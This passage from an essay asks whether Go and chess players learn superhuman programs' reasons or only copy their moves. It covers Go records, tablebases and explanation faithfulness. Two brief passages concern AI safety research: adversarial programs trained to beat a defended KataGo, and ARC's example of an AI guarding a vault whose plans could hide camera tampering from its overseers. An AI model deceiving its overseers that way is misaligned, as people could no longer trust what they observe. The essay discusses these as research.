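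Analysis would have worked better, as long as the student did it herself. Once a human counts the empty points around the ring, the danger is not hard to see. But she would have to look at a position that seldom arises, and then trust her own reading over an engine that puts her winning chances at 99%. Few players would do that after years in which the engine has been right in nearly every such disagreement.

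A more demanding test would use an opponent trained to attack the concept. For a chess concept, researchers could start games from its prototype positions, let AlphaZero play the side that the concept favours, and train another program solely to beat AlphaZero from those positions. If that program regularly won from positions that AlphaZero evaluates as winning for itself, the concept would be suspect however many grandmasters had learned it. If the program failed, the concept would gain only a little support, because another attacker might still succeed. After nine rounds of training, the defended version of KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers at moderate search, but at 512 visits it still lost most of its games to a new attacker that Tseng and colleagues had trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended version.

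## Have players learned the machines' reasons or copied their moves?

Professional Go players have studied the moves of superhuman programs since 2016. They far outnumber the four grandmasters, have had years rather than hours to learn, and have tested what they learned against opponents motivated to punish their mistakes. Their game records show that their play has changed a good deal, but it is harder to tell whether they know why the programs' moves are good or only what the moves are.

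### A test for copying

Copied moves stop helping once the position leaves the memorised line. Suppose a player has memorised twelve moves of a program's favourite opening, and her opponent plays something else on move 7. If she has only copied the moves, her eighth move should be no better than it would have been before she saw the program, but if she has grasped a reason for them, she should still be able to use it in the new position.

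Go complicates this test because much of the opening consists of set sequences in the corners, which players call joseki. A player can memorise one and use it on a board whose other three corners match nothing on record, so the whole position is new even though the corner she is playing in is not.

A stricter test is to change something the move depends on. Some corner sequences rely on a ladder, a chase in which one player's stones flee diagonally across the board while the other player keeps them one move from capture. If the fleeing stones reach a friendly stone on the far side, they escape and the chaser is usually in serious trouble. Adding such a stone tests whether a player knows why the sequence works and checks the far corner first, or has only copied the sequence and plays it regardless.

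The fact that players adopt a machine's moves therefore does little by itself to show that they understand the reasons for them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with David Silver of the AlphaGo team about AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by self-play. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the joseki that humans play, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says that professionals now study the program's joseki, which have become the norm in top-level competition. Players could have adopted these joseki because they understood the reasons for them, or they could have copied the moves without understanding them.

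### Published games and open analysis

AlphaGo's games showed players only the moves it had played. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, let them enter any position and see its candidate moves, its estimate of each move's chance of winning, and its predicted continuation of the game. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to examine which kind of information helped players.

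They analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero choose a move of its own in the same position, and then calculated

gap = V(after the program's move) − V(after the player's move)

where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The gap is zero if the player found the program's move, and it averaged 3.52 percentage points.

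The gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 moves of the game. Each player's 51st to 140th moves did not visibly improve.

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little access to the programs, so they provide a comparison group. Their gap stayed roughly flat, differing significantly from its starting level in only one month, while the other players' gap fell. The soldiers played fewer games, which makes a real change harder to detect, but Shin and colleagues say a direct comparison of the two groups' changes confirms the result. Soldiers also missed most tournaments and heard less about new ideas from colleagues, so time spent with the programs may not explain the whole difference.

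Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's "reasoning processes" rather than its actions. This "reasoning" consists of candidate moves, win percentages and expected continuations, none of which explains why a move works. But a player who can try her own move and see how the program refutes it is in a good position to work out the reason.

A player with Leela Zero is as well placed to copy its moves as to learn its reasons. AlphaGo's published games showed only one move in each position, and those positions would hardly ever recur, whereas Leela Zero could supply a move for any position she expected to reach. Players improved after its release, as we should expect both if they were learning reasons and if they finally had enough material to memorise.

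### The teacher marks the exam

In this study Leela Zero both taught the players and graded them, so a bad habit picked up from the program would count as an improvement, as it would in the grandmasters' scores.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a longer account of the research, checks the measure against the results of games. In the early and middle game, winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88. Some difference is almost inevitable, because both players start with a chance of about 50% and the winner ends at 100%, so over a whole game the loser must lose about 50 points more than the winner by the program's estimates. The check shows that Leela Zero's estimates tend to favour the eventual winner before the endgame, but not whether the gap was smaller in 2019 because people played better or only because they played more like Leela Zero.

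Game results can't easily settle that either, because every win is another player's loss. If all professionals improved equally, their winning percentages would stay the same.

The second study in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* applies the measure to a professional who cheated in a match with a program's help, to test whether the measure is sensitive enough to detect it. That sensitivity is a drawback for telling whether players have learned reasons or copied moves, because a cheat can relay a program's moves without understanding them and his gap will shrink just as a good student's does.

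### Better moves in new positions

The most thorough attempt to rule out copying is *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo to grade the first 60 moves of each game. Each move's score is 100% minus the difference in win probability between KataGo's move and the player's, so matching KataGo's move scores 100%. Scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

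They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game. These moves began to come earlier and became much better. The table shows average quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before 2016. The figures combine the published regression coefficients, which adjust for the player and the move number.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
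|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The first new move in a game, the one that departs from known sequences of play, used to be about 0.6 points worse than an ordinary move and is now about 0.1 points worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. But each game has only one first new move, so these moves account for about 3% of the total gain in the first 60 moves.

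The other 97% is more relevant to copying. More than half of the first new moves come before move 10, and 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21. Most of the moves in the second row therefore also come from positions that no earlier game had reached by the same sequence of moves, where a memorised game is no help.

Shin and colleagues test the memorisation explanation in several ways. They first remove all the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and find that the remaining moves improved as well. Players can't have copied these remaining moves from the version of KataGo used in the test, but they could have copied them from Leela Zero or a different version of KataGo.

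Memorising some of KataGo's moves can also make a player's other moves appear to improve, even if she understands nothing better than before. Suppose she makes six mistakes, three that lose 1 point each and three that lose 5, for an average loss of 3. She then memorises the right answers to two of the 5-point mistakes. Those two moves now match KataGo's, so the analysis excludes them. The remaining mistakes lose 1, 1, 1 and 5 points, for an average of 2.

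Shin and colleagues found that move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when practically every game is new. This is good evidence against players memorising whole games, but weaker evidence against them memorising joseki, which they can still use in an empty corner.

They then examine replies to an opponent who departs from KataGo's preferred sequence, and find that those replies improved too. In principle this is the test with the opponent's surprise on move 7, but in their example the opponent departs on move 3, and a professional could easily have prepared the reply on move 4 with a program. About 60% of human moves differ from KataGo's choice, so many of the departures they analyse must come early.

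The first new move in a game came earlier even when it differed from KataGo's choice. The rise in novelty also hardly changed when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if they had been played before 2016. So players weren't simply replaying the programs' games. But anyone can leave known sequences early by playing an odd move, so we need to explain why the new moves were better, not just why they came earlier.

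The conclusion that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation seems right. Researchers could go further with the same records by using the ladder test. They could collect corner sequences that the programs made popular and find games in which a distant stone made the usual continuation bad. If professionals got better at choosing the alternative in those games, they would have learned when the sequence works. Researchers would still need KataGo to evaluate the moves in most cases, but reading out a ladder is easy enough for a human to check.

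### Who gained most

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi and three colleagues, 2023; published in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2025) compares different groups of professionals. The study covers nearly 750,000 moves, according to *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025). Players of all levels improved, but younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI improved more. Weaker players benefited more at the margin.

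The link with exposure is further evidence that the programs caused the change. Weaker players' larger gains could come from either copying moves or learning the reasons for them. Copying would help weaker players more because it replaces larger mistakes, but they also have more reasons left to learn.

The same four researchers published *The Dual Edges of AI: Advancing knowledge while reducing diversity* in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) summarise its finding on diversity as convergence onto fewer patterns. In an earlier working paper, described in MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* (2023), the four had examined every move in 69,974 professional games from 2003 to 2021 for signs of new knowledge.

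Play may have become both more novel and less diverse because players combine fewer patterns in new ways. With only five patterns to choose from in each of the four corners, there are 625 combinations, and many more if the order of play counts. Every game could then be new as a whole while its corners looked increasingly alike. If so, part of the improvement in new positions could come from copied joseki.

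Players choosing the same moves doesn't prove that they are copying, though. If one way of playing a corner is best, everyone who understands why will play it.

### Openings and entangled positions

Bret Beheim's (2025) study of Go openings places the change in a longer history. Cerioli and colleagues report its finding that professionals' opening strategies changed rapidly soon after AlphaGo and then settled down. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* cites the same study for shifts in opening moves that look less "alien" against the historical background. We'd expect this pattern of rapid change and then stability when players absorb new knowledge, whether or not they understand it.

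Cerioli and colleagues study how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other, rather than individual moves. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. KataGo estimates who will end up owning each part of the board, first as the position stands and then with a stone added at a random empty point. Two nearby parts get a strong link if their estimates tend to shift together. The strength also depends on the number of empty points next to a group and the size of a contested area. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many parts are strongly linked at once. If the only link is between two areas and has strength 1, the tension is 1. If a third area is linked to both at the same strength, the tension rises to 2.

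They measured professional games from 1980 to 2026 in twelve periods, with about 150 games in each. Tension was fairly steady until 2007, began to climb after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. Modern professionals play positions almost as entangled as Leela Zero's.

The rise thus began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start with Crazy Stone and other early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. A new generation of players with its own style would fit the dates at least as well, and so might a change in the archive's mix of tournaments. We therefore can't attribute the whole rise to superhuman programs.

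Greater skill alone is unlikely to explain the rise in tension, because among players of different ranks, tension falls with skill. Beginners, who constantly fight at close quarters, produce the most entangled positions. Modern professionals also don't seem to have copied the superficial habits of the tournament programs in the study, which play further from the previous move and make less contact with enemy stones. Professionals now play slightly closer to the previous move and make slightly more contact than players did before 2016.

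A player can't memorise tension across a whole board, but it could be a by-product of things she has memorised, for instance if the new joseki leave corners unsettled into the middlegame. Cerioli and colleagues also report that professionals now make almost no serious errors in the first 40 moves but make them on about 5–10% of middlegame moves, while the programs' error rate in balanced games stays low throughout. They suggest that players have learned to enter more complex positions than they can easily handle. Some may be following the programs into positions whose point they only partly understand.

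Cerioli and colleagues also use KataGo as their measure. They checked its ownership estimates against Leela Zero's and found broad agreement, but the two programs are closely related, so the check is not very independent. They acknowledge that KataGo may count fewer errors for programs that share its design, and they list the kind of blind spot that Wang and colleagues found as another limitation.

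### Less to go on in chess

Professional chess players were preparing with strong engines long before AlphaZero, so chess has no clear dividing date like March 2016 in Go. A change in play after 2017 could come from AlphaZero's ideas or simply from better versions of the older engines. Cerioli and colleagues cite Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka's 2023 study of training with chess computers among the work that links exposure to AI with better or more novel moves. A player who trains against a machine may learn its ideas, but she may also just get more practice, so better results after such training don't show what she has learned.

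*Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of the chess experts asked agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles less diverse. Copying is a natural explanation, since chess players are notorious for memorising computer lines, but the survey covered style rather than understanding. Despite its weaknesses, the grandmaster study is more direct evidence on whether players learned AlphaZero's ideas, because it tested them in positions they hadn't seen before.

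### A strategy passed down a chain

One laboratory experiment avoids the problem of the related judge because the task's rules determine the score. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people online for *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. Each participant made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points, and could see only the links leading out of the current node.

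The obvious strategy is to take the best link on offer, which usually means shuttling between nodes for 200 points a time and earning at most 2,000. A better one is to accept a loss of 50 three times in a row. This opens up a hidden level with links worth 400, so a player can earn

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

A small neural network learned the better strategy by trial and error in a few minutes. Like most people, it found the obvious strategy first.

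Brinkmann and colleagues then formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. All the later players were human. Each chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' scores but not which were machines. The learner watched four solutions, repeated them, and tried the same networks alone. The learner then tried four new networks, and those solutions became the lessons for the next generation.

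Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In each of the fifteen populations that began with machines, at least one player in the next generation learned it. Nine of those populations kept it to the end, four generations after the machines were gone, and the other six lost it.

A population counted as keeping the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points in every generation. This is a generous standard because it depends only on the best player. In the final generation, the mean score was about 1,815 points in the populations that had started with machines and 1,586 in the others. The difference is much larger than chance would produce, but many players evidently never mastered the strategy.

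Some players could say what they had learned. Before watching anyone else, 2.7% of the later players in the machine populations described accepting losses on purpose. Afterwards 39.8% did, compared with 1.9% in the all-human populations. One player advised others to "take a loss for the first three moves". Another, who hadn't discovered the strategy, wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all".

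Players could not have succeeded by copying a memorised route, because every network they had to solve alone was new to them. Their scores also show that the lesson was sound, at least in this task, without relying on a machine's evaluation.

However, the players could have earned high scores without understanding why the strategy works, just by following the rule "take a loss whenever you see one." Some evidently did understand that the losses lead to a richer level, since one explained that an early loss lets you collect 400 points on each remaining move. The experiment couldn't separate these players from the rule-followers, because Brinkmann and colleagues had removed the roughly 9% of networks in which seeking losses did worse than taking the best link on offer. Those networks would have tested understanding in the same way as the pawn on h7 in the queen sacrifice. A player who understood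 the reason might have noticed that the losses weren't leading to a richer level, while one who only knew the rule would have gone on losing points.

The researchers also adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilot studies until the strategy was too hard for people to discover but easy enough to learn. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a general lesson from a machine and pass it on, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed in doing this with a machine's discoveries in Go or chess.

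### How much of the change is evidence of reasons?

The 2021 study found no improvement after each player's 50th move. If professionals had acquired the programs' general understanding of Go, they should have improved throughout the game. A better sense of which groups are safe, for example, would help on move 150 as much as on move 30. The result suggests that they learned things specific to the opening and early middlegame, where preparing with a program helps most.

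Some real reasons apply only in the opening. "An early move in this corner is worth more than people used to think" may be a sound reason, but it no longer applies by move 150. Later positions also resemble each other less, which makes even a good idea harder to recognise. The lack of improvement later in the game therefore counts against a general transfer of understanding, but not against the learning of particular reasons.

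The change in professional Go is therefore strong evidence that people learned from the programs and fairly good evidence that they learned more than fixed lines. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that they learned a mixture of joseki they reproduce, rules of thumb they apply without quite knowing why, and some reasons they could defend against an opponent who deviates. The published measures combine all of these in one average, and nobody has estimated the share of each. The improvement is weaker evidence that the machines' reasons are sound than its size suggests, because programs related to the ones players learned from did nearly all the scoring.

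## Can a machine's reason be sound and still impossible to teach?

Perhaps Go professionals didn't improve at moves later in the game because the programs' reasons for them were sound but harder to learn. This is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which Go moves are best. In chess endings with few pieces, an endgame tablebase shows which moves are best, so wrong moves can't explain a failure to learn from it.

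### Two bishops against a knight

Chess books used to say that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by using a set-up named after Kling and Horwitz, two nineteenth-century analysts. In 1983 the endgame magazine *EG* published results from a database that Ken Thompson had computed at Bell Laboratories, which showed that the bishops win even against that set-up.

The database covers about 121 million arrangements of the five pieces, including illegal ones, but explains none of them. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes how A. J. Roycroft, the editor of the magazine *EG*, whom it calls the world's foremost endgame scholar, tried to learn the ending from the database. Researchers tested him after he had studied it. He couldn't master all of it, but he achieved "at least partial mastery". He also divided one long winning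 line into five phases, and *EG* published detailed descriptions of how to win.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to an ending they expected to be harder, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a 71-move win, the longest in the database, and asked them to describe its phases or any other patterns they saw. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. The researchers thought the problem's complexity had awed the other ten. But those ten may also not have wanted to spend time annotating 71 moves of an ending they might never play, so their silence is poor evidence that the ending is beyond them.

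Michie and Hayes-Michie call a domain "ultra-complex" if experts have no effective concepts for it and cannot construct any unaided. They hoped machines could construct the concepts and then teach them. On their view, an expert who fails to learn from a raw table might still learn from a better teacher.

People have learned useful things from such tables. John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, used them to write several books on endings. Nunn (1993) describes using databases to check and correct existing theory, to analyse endings from real games, and to extend theory by exploring an ending interactively. In this exploration he highlights mutual zugzwangs, positions in which either player would be worse off having to move.

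For example, suppose that White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, while Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the opponent's pawn. The pawns block each other, so the player to move must move her king away, losing her pawn and the game. A student who understands this can try to reach the position when it is her opponent's turn. She can also look for the same standoff on files where she has never seen it. The table is correct about all of these positions, but the student needs only one idea to play them.

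### A win with no known short explanation

In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed the endgame of rook and knight against two knights. In one of his positions White wins in 246 moves, with the first capture on move 243. There are no pawns, so nothing on the board visibly advances.

In the first 21 moves of this line, White moves the king 17 times and the rook four times. The king reaches e5 on move 2, goes as far as e2 and c4, and returns to e5 on move 21. The rook goes to h7, h5, h1 and h3. White's knight first moves on move 22. By the table's count, the first 21 moves bring White 21 moves closer to winning a knight, but nobody seems to have explained in general terms what they improve.

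(A tournament player could not actually win this way, because her opponent could claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

Some details of the line come from how Stiller's program worked. It searched for the quickest capture that leads to a simpler win, rather than the quickest checkmate. That is the only reason White takes a knight on move 243, when a rook check would have led to mate one move sooner.

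A solution can be explained even if it is long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, but the recipe is short. The player moves everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then puts the others back on top of it, using the same recipe for each smaller stack.

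The record lengths of chess endings are therefore a poor guide to whether people could learn them. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* gives a seven-piece position that takes 517 moves to reach a simpler win, another that takes 549 moves to reach mate, and an eight-piece position that takes 584. A 584-move win with a recipe would be easier to teach than a 30-move win without one. Students don't lack examples to study. Lichess' *Op1* announces free access to a large subset of practical eight-piece positions, which fills 63 tebibytes.

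### Is "it wins by force" a reason?

If a student asks why White should start Stiller's line by moving the king to e6, the only answer available is that the move wins by force. Does that answer count as a reason for the move?

This move is good because White has a winning answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, until mate. This is a fact about the position, so it is a sound reason, but it is enormous when written out. If Black had just three replies to consider each time, the first 20 moves alone would produce 3²⁰ lines, or about 3.5 billion. Many lines lead to the same positions, so a table can store the whole ending, but the table still has billions of entries.

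"It wins by force" means only that this huge structure exists, which is true of every winning move in every won position. A student who hears it learns that the move wins but gets no better at finding the next one.

The table can also be described by a short procedure. It starts with all the checkmates, finds the positions from which White can reach one, then finds the positions in which Black can't avoid those, and keeps working backwards. A student could learn this procedure in five minutes, and it generates every correct move, but she would have to carry out billions of steps to use it. Ai and colleagues' work on noughts and crosses suggested that a rule doesn't help people if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, and this is an extreme case.

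In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) draw on experience and the theory of computation to suggest that some chess moves may have no succinct explanation. Researchers believe that evaluating game trees in general lies outside NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. If so, some won positions have no short proof that they are won.

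This suggests that sound reasons can be very long, but it doesn't settle any particular case. The theory is about games whose size can grow without limit, while chess is always played on 64 squares. A student also needs much less than a proof. The advice "Put your rooks on open files" proves nothing about any position, but it helps people choose moves. The fact that makes Stiller's first move good is a sound reason that nobody can learn at present, but there may be a shorter reason that nobody has found.

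### Calculation, small factors and missing words

A pupil may fail to learn a sound reason because it takes too much calculation, combines too many small factors, or depends on a pattern people have no word for. The move may also be good only for a player who can follow it up exactly. These obstacles need different remedies.

Schut and colleagues say a machine can become superhuman through raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or knowledge that people don't yet have. Their study deals only with the last two. When a move is good because of a long forced line, a person may be able to check every step even though she would never have found the line herself.

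How much calculation is too much depends on the concepts a player already has. A beginner counts moves to find out whether a king can catch a runaway pawn on h4. An experienced player pictures the square with corners on d4, d8, h8 and h4. The king catches the pawn if it can step inside that square on its next move and nothing is in the way. This idea replaces several moves of calculation, which were the only reason players could give before the idea was discovered.

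A sound reason can also be hard to teach because it combines many small factors. In a simplified example, a position has 101 independent features, each of which counts equally for either move A or move B, and the better move is the one with more features in its favour. A student who learns to judge five of the features perfectly and goes with their majority will choose the better move about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if she guesses. With 25 features, she will be right about two-thirds of the time. Everything she learned is true, but a controlled experiment would need about 600 puzzles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 50% to 58%. The method for extracting AlphaZero's concepts favours sparse vectors, so it may miss reasons of this type.

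A pattern may also be simple for the machine but have no name in any human language, which makes it harder to explain in words than to show by example. Schut and colleagues say that communicating such knowledge may require new language. They avoided the problem by teaching the grandmasters through examples. Michie and Hayes-Michie observe that human experts can't state most of what they know, and that they teach apprentices mainly through carefully ordered examples.

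Even a grandmaster who knows all the relevant concepts may not think to apply them. Schut and colleagues conjecture that humans develop biases about which concepts matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations without those biases. If so, learning a machine's reason partly requires unlearning these biases, and a strong player has more of them to unlearn than a beginner.

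### When the best move is the wrong one to play

Suppose that a player can choose between a sacrifice and a quiet move. The sacrifice wins if she finds the only good move on each of the next five turns, and loses if she misses one. The quiet move leads to a comfortable position in which natural moves are good enough, and scores 0.65 points on average whoever plays it. If p is her chance of finding each exact move, and the chances are independent, the expected score of the sacrifice is

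p⁵ × 1 + (1 − p⁵) × 0 = p⁵

| Chance of finding each exact move | Sacrifice | Quiet move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.65 | Sacrifice |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.65 | Sacrifice |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.65 | Quiet move |
| 85% | 0.44 | 0.65 | Quiet move |

An engine that finds every exact move should sacrifice, but a human who finds 85% of them should play the quiet move, with the sacrifice as her second choice. The two moves are equally good for a player who finds about 92%.

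Suppose a lesson raises her from 85% to 90%. She has learned a good deal about this type of position, and her expected score from the sacrifice has risen by a third, but she should still play the quiet move. If researchers score her by agreement with the engine, as Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters, she gets zero both before and after the lesson.

The sacrifice has a sound reason in the sense used so far, because it wins against any defence, whether or not anyone notices. But whether she should play it also depends on a fact about her. She can understand that the move wins and still be right not to play it.

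Hamade and colleagues note that players often follow an engine's recommendation and then can't continue successfully, and they built chess programs to address this problem. In their main experiment, two teams play each other, each with one strong program and one weak one. Before every move, a coin toss decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. The weak program is Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, here at a level around the bottom fifth of players on Lichess. The strong program on one team is a small version of Lc0, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero.

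One of the strong programs on the other side was what Hamade and colleagues call an "expector". For each possible move, it works out what the players would do under each of the four outcomes of the next two coin tosses, then picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. The expector's team took 66.5% of the points against Lc0's team, but the expector took only 14% when it played Lc0 alone in ordinary chess.

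The averages for individual moves show how a weaker program could do better. By a strong engine's estimate, each of the expector's moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Lc0's. But the expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Lc0's weak partner lost 4.21. The expector left its partner easier positions and gave the weak player on the other side harder ones. A team in which Maia also took the strong program's place did not have the same success, so weaker play was not an advantage in itself.

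Human players sometimes adapt their choices to a weaker partner too. In "hand and brain" chess, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses how to move it. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who says he often makes a suboptimal choice because it suits a weaker partner better.

Hamade and colleagues propose that a strong player's move is interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. This test usefully relies on results rather than agreement, but it measures something other than understanding. A weak player may do very well after a queen exchange simply because fewer things can go wrong. Their weak players were also programs rather than people, and the expector had exact models of all of them, whereas no chess coach has exact models of her pupils.

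### Can teaching keep pace with training?

Even with unlimited patience and an AI system to help them, teachers might not be able to teach people everything a machine had learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives reasons for this doubt in its 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", which is about how to translate between a machine's model of the world and a human's.

Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people can watch only through a camera. The system may predict that a thief will tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and people who watch the video will see nothing wrong. One proposal is for people to study with an AI system's help until they understand what the machine understands and can judge its plans for themselves.

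ARC objects that human learning may not keep up with a network's training. Training adjusts the network's parameters directly and keeps whatever improves its predictions, even if nobody could put it into words. People have to think of hypotheses, test them and explain them to each other. An AI assistant may speed this up, but there is no guarantee that people will ever learn everything the network has learned.

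AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, about 240 times the 182,500 that a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years. This ratio overstates the gap in knowledge, because people learn much more from each game. They also don't have to rediscover what a machine has found. It is easier, for example, to learn the rule about the runaway pawn than to invent it.

The report deliberately considers worst cases because ARC wants a method that would work however a machine thinks, so a single conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. The argument therefore shows that teaching could fall behind, but not how often it does. Stiller's ending is an actual case in which people have had perfect answers for decades but, as far as anyone knows, no short explanation.

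People can understand the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" even if they could never follow how it was stolen, just as a beginner can understand the claim that White wins a chess ending without knowing why. The beginner can test that claim by letting the tablebase play White against every defence she can think of. The people watching the vault have no such test, because the camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there. So a reason that nobody can learn is less of a problem in chess, where people can at least confirm that the moves work.

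### Better lessons and new words

An optimist could reply that people may fail to learn a machine's concept because it was taught badly. Kim and colleagues want machines to teach through conversation and keep track of what each pupil knows. They imagine an AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a concept under a made-up name, "super_chess_37", design puzzles around it and answer her questions.

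The grandmasters had nothing like this and could not ask questions. In a conversation, a player could learn whether she had missed a key reply or misunderstood the whole plan. That would help her follow up a sacrifice and might help her unlearn an old habit. It is less clear how conversation could help with 101 small factors, unless some tend to occur together, so that a single idea can cover them.

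So far this is only a proposal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of a machine's knowledge may exceed what an individual user can take in. They also acknowledge that the lessons would be hard to evaluate, because each pupil's answers shape what she is taught and no two pupils get the same lesson.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts and that we should develop new words for them. A good new word is general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. They demonstrate the idea with two new words for a language model. One lets people control the length of its answers, and the other gives them more varied answers. Both demonstrations are about controlling a machine, and they don't test whether a person can learn a machine's concept from a new word.

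Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a case in which a person named a machine's concept. An older program, CIGOL, learned from examples which positions of king and rook against king are illegal. A user entered two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The white king was on c4 and the black king on d5 in the first, and they were on c5 and d6 in the second. The user rejected CIGOL's first rule, which ignored the ranks. CIGOL then introduced a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and labelled it "p39". When it prompted the user for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

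The name made the concept easy to understand, but it also added to the concept's meaning. At that point p39 covered only two pairs of numbers, each in a fixed order. It did not include 5 being adjacent to 4, or 1 being adjacent to 2. Michie and Hayes-Michie remark that in another domain a user might have called the same relation "successor". By choosing a familiar word, the user generalized from two examples, and the generalization happened to be right.

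A label such as "super_chess_37" avoids borrowing a meaning that may not fit, but it starts out with no meaning, so the pupil still has to learn the concept from examples or analysis. The word could later help her recall the pattern, ask whether it is present in a new position, or discuss it with other players. Chess players did not learn to recognise zugzwang by hearing the German word, but the word has probably made the concept easier to pass on.

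### What can a failed lesson show?

A failed lesson is stronger evidence that a concept is unsound when the teaching method works more reliably for sound concepts. Suppose we think a concept is equally likely to be sound or mere noise, and that lessons on noise appear to succeed 8% of the time. If the method successfully teaches 60% of sound concepts, a failure should lower our confidence that the concept is sound from 50% to 30%. If it teaches only 20% of them, our confidence should fall only to 47%.

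Researchers could estimate this success rate by also teaching concepts they already know are sound. They might take little-known principles from endgame tablebases, check that the players don't know them, and teach them with the same number of examples in the same time. If the players learned most of these principles but not AlphaZero's concept, that would be some reason to doubt the concept. If they learned none of them, the lesson was probably inadequate. The comparison would work only if the principles were about as hard to learn as the concept, and nobody knows how to measure that in advance.

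Schut and colleagues had no such comparison, so the grandmasters' failure to improve on five of the concepts is very weak evidence about whether those concepts are sound. Their improvement on the other eight also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had selected all 13 partly because another network could learn them. That probably removed many of the hardest cases.

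Showing that nobody could ever learn a concept is harder still, because a failed lesson involves only a particular pupil, a particular teacher and a limited time. After one afternoon with the database, Roycroft might well have learned nothing useful about two bishops against a knight, even though the bishops would still have been winning.

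## Does a reason people can learn describe how the network chose?

In studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmasters may have learned good ideas that had nothing to do with why AlphaZero played them, just as a student can learn a sound reason from an endgame tablebase that contains no reasons. Their scores can't show whether those ideas played any part in the network's choice of moves, because they measure only how well the grandmasters did.

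### Convincing and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes explanations and was trained on explanations that people wrote. Such a component might write excellent chess commentary. After a rook move to an open file, it would write that rooks belong on open files, because annotators write that about such moves. It would write the same thing if the program had moved the rook for some other reason, because its training never rewarded accurate descriptions of the program.

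Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences. That leaves open whether faithfulness matters as much to a chess player.

An explanation can teach people something without being faithful to how the network chose its move. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists uses of human explanations that include helping someone make better decisions in future, checking whether the explainer understands, assigning blame, and persuading. The grandmaster study tested whether AlphaZero's lines helped players make better decisions. A false account of the network could also help them do that. Grandmasters would learn nothing from a printout of every activation and visit count, even though it would be a completely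 faithful account of the process behind a move.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

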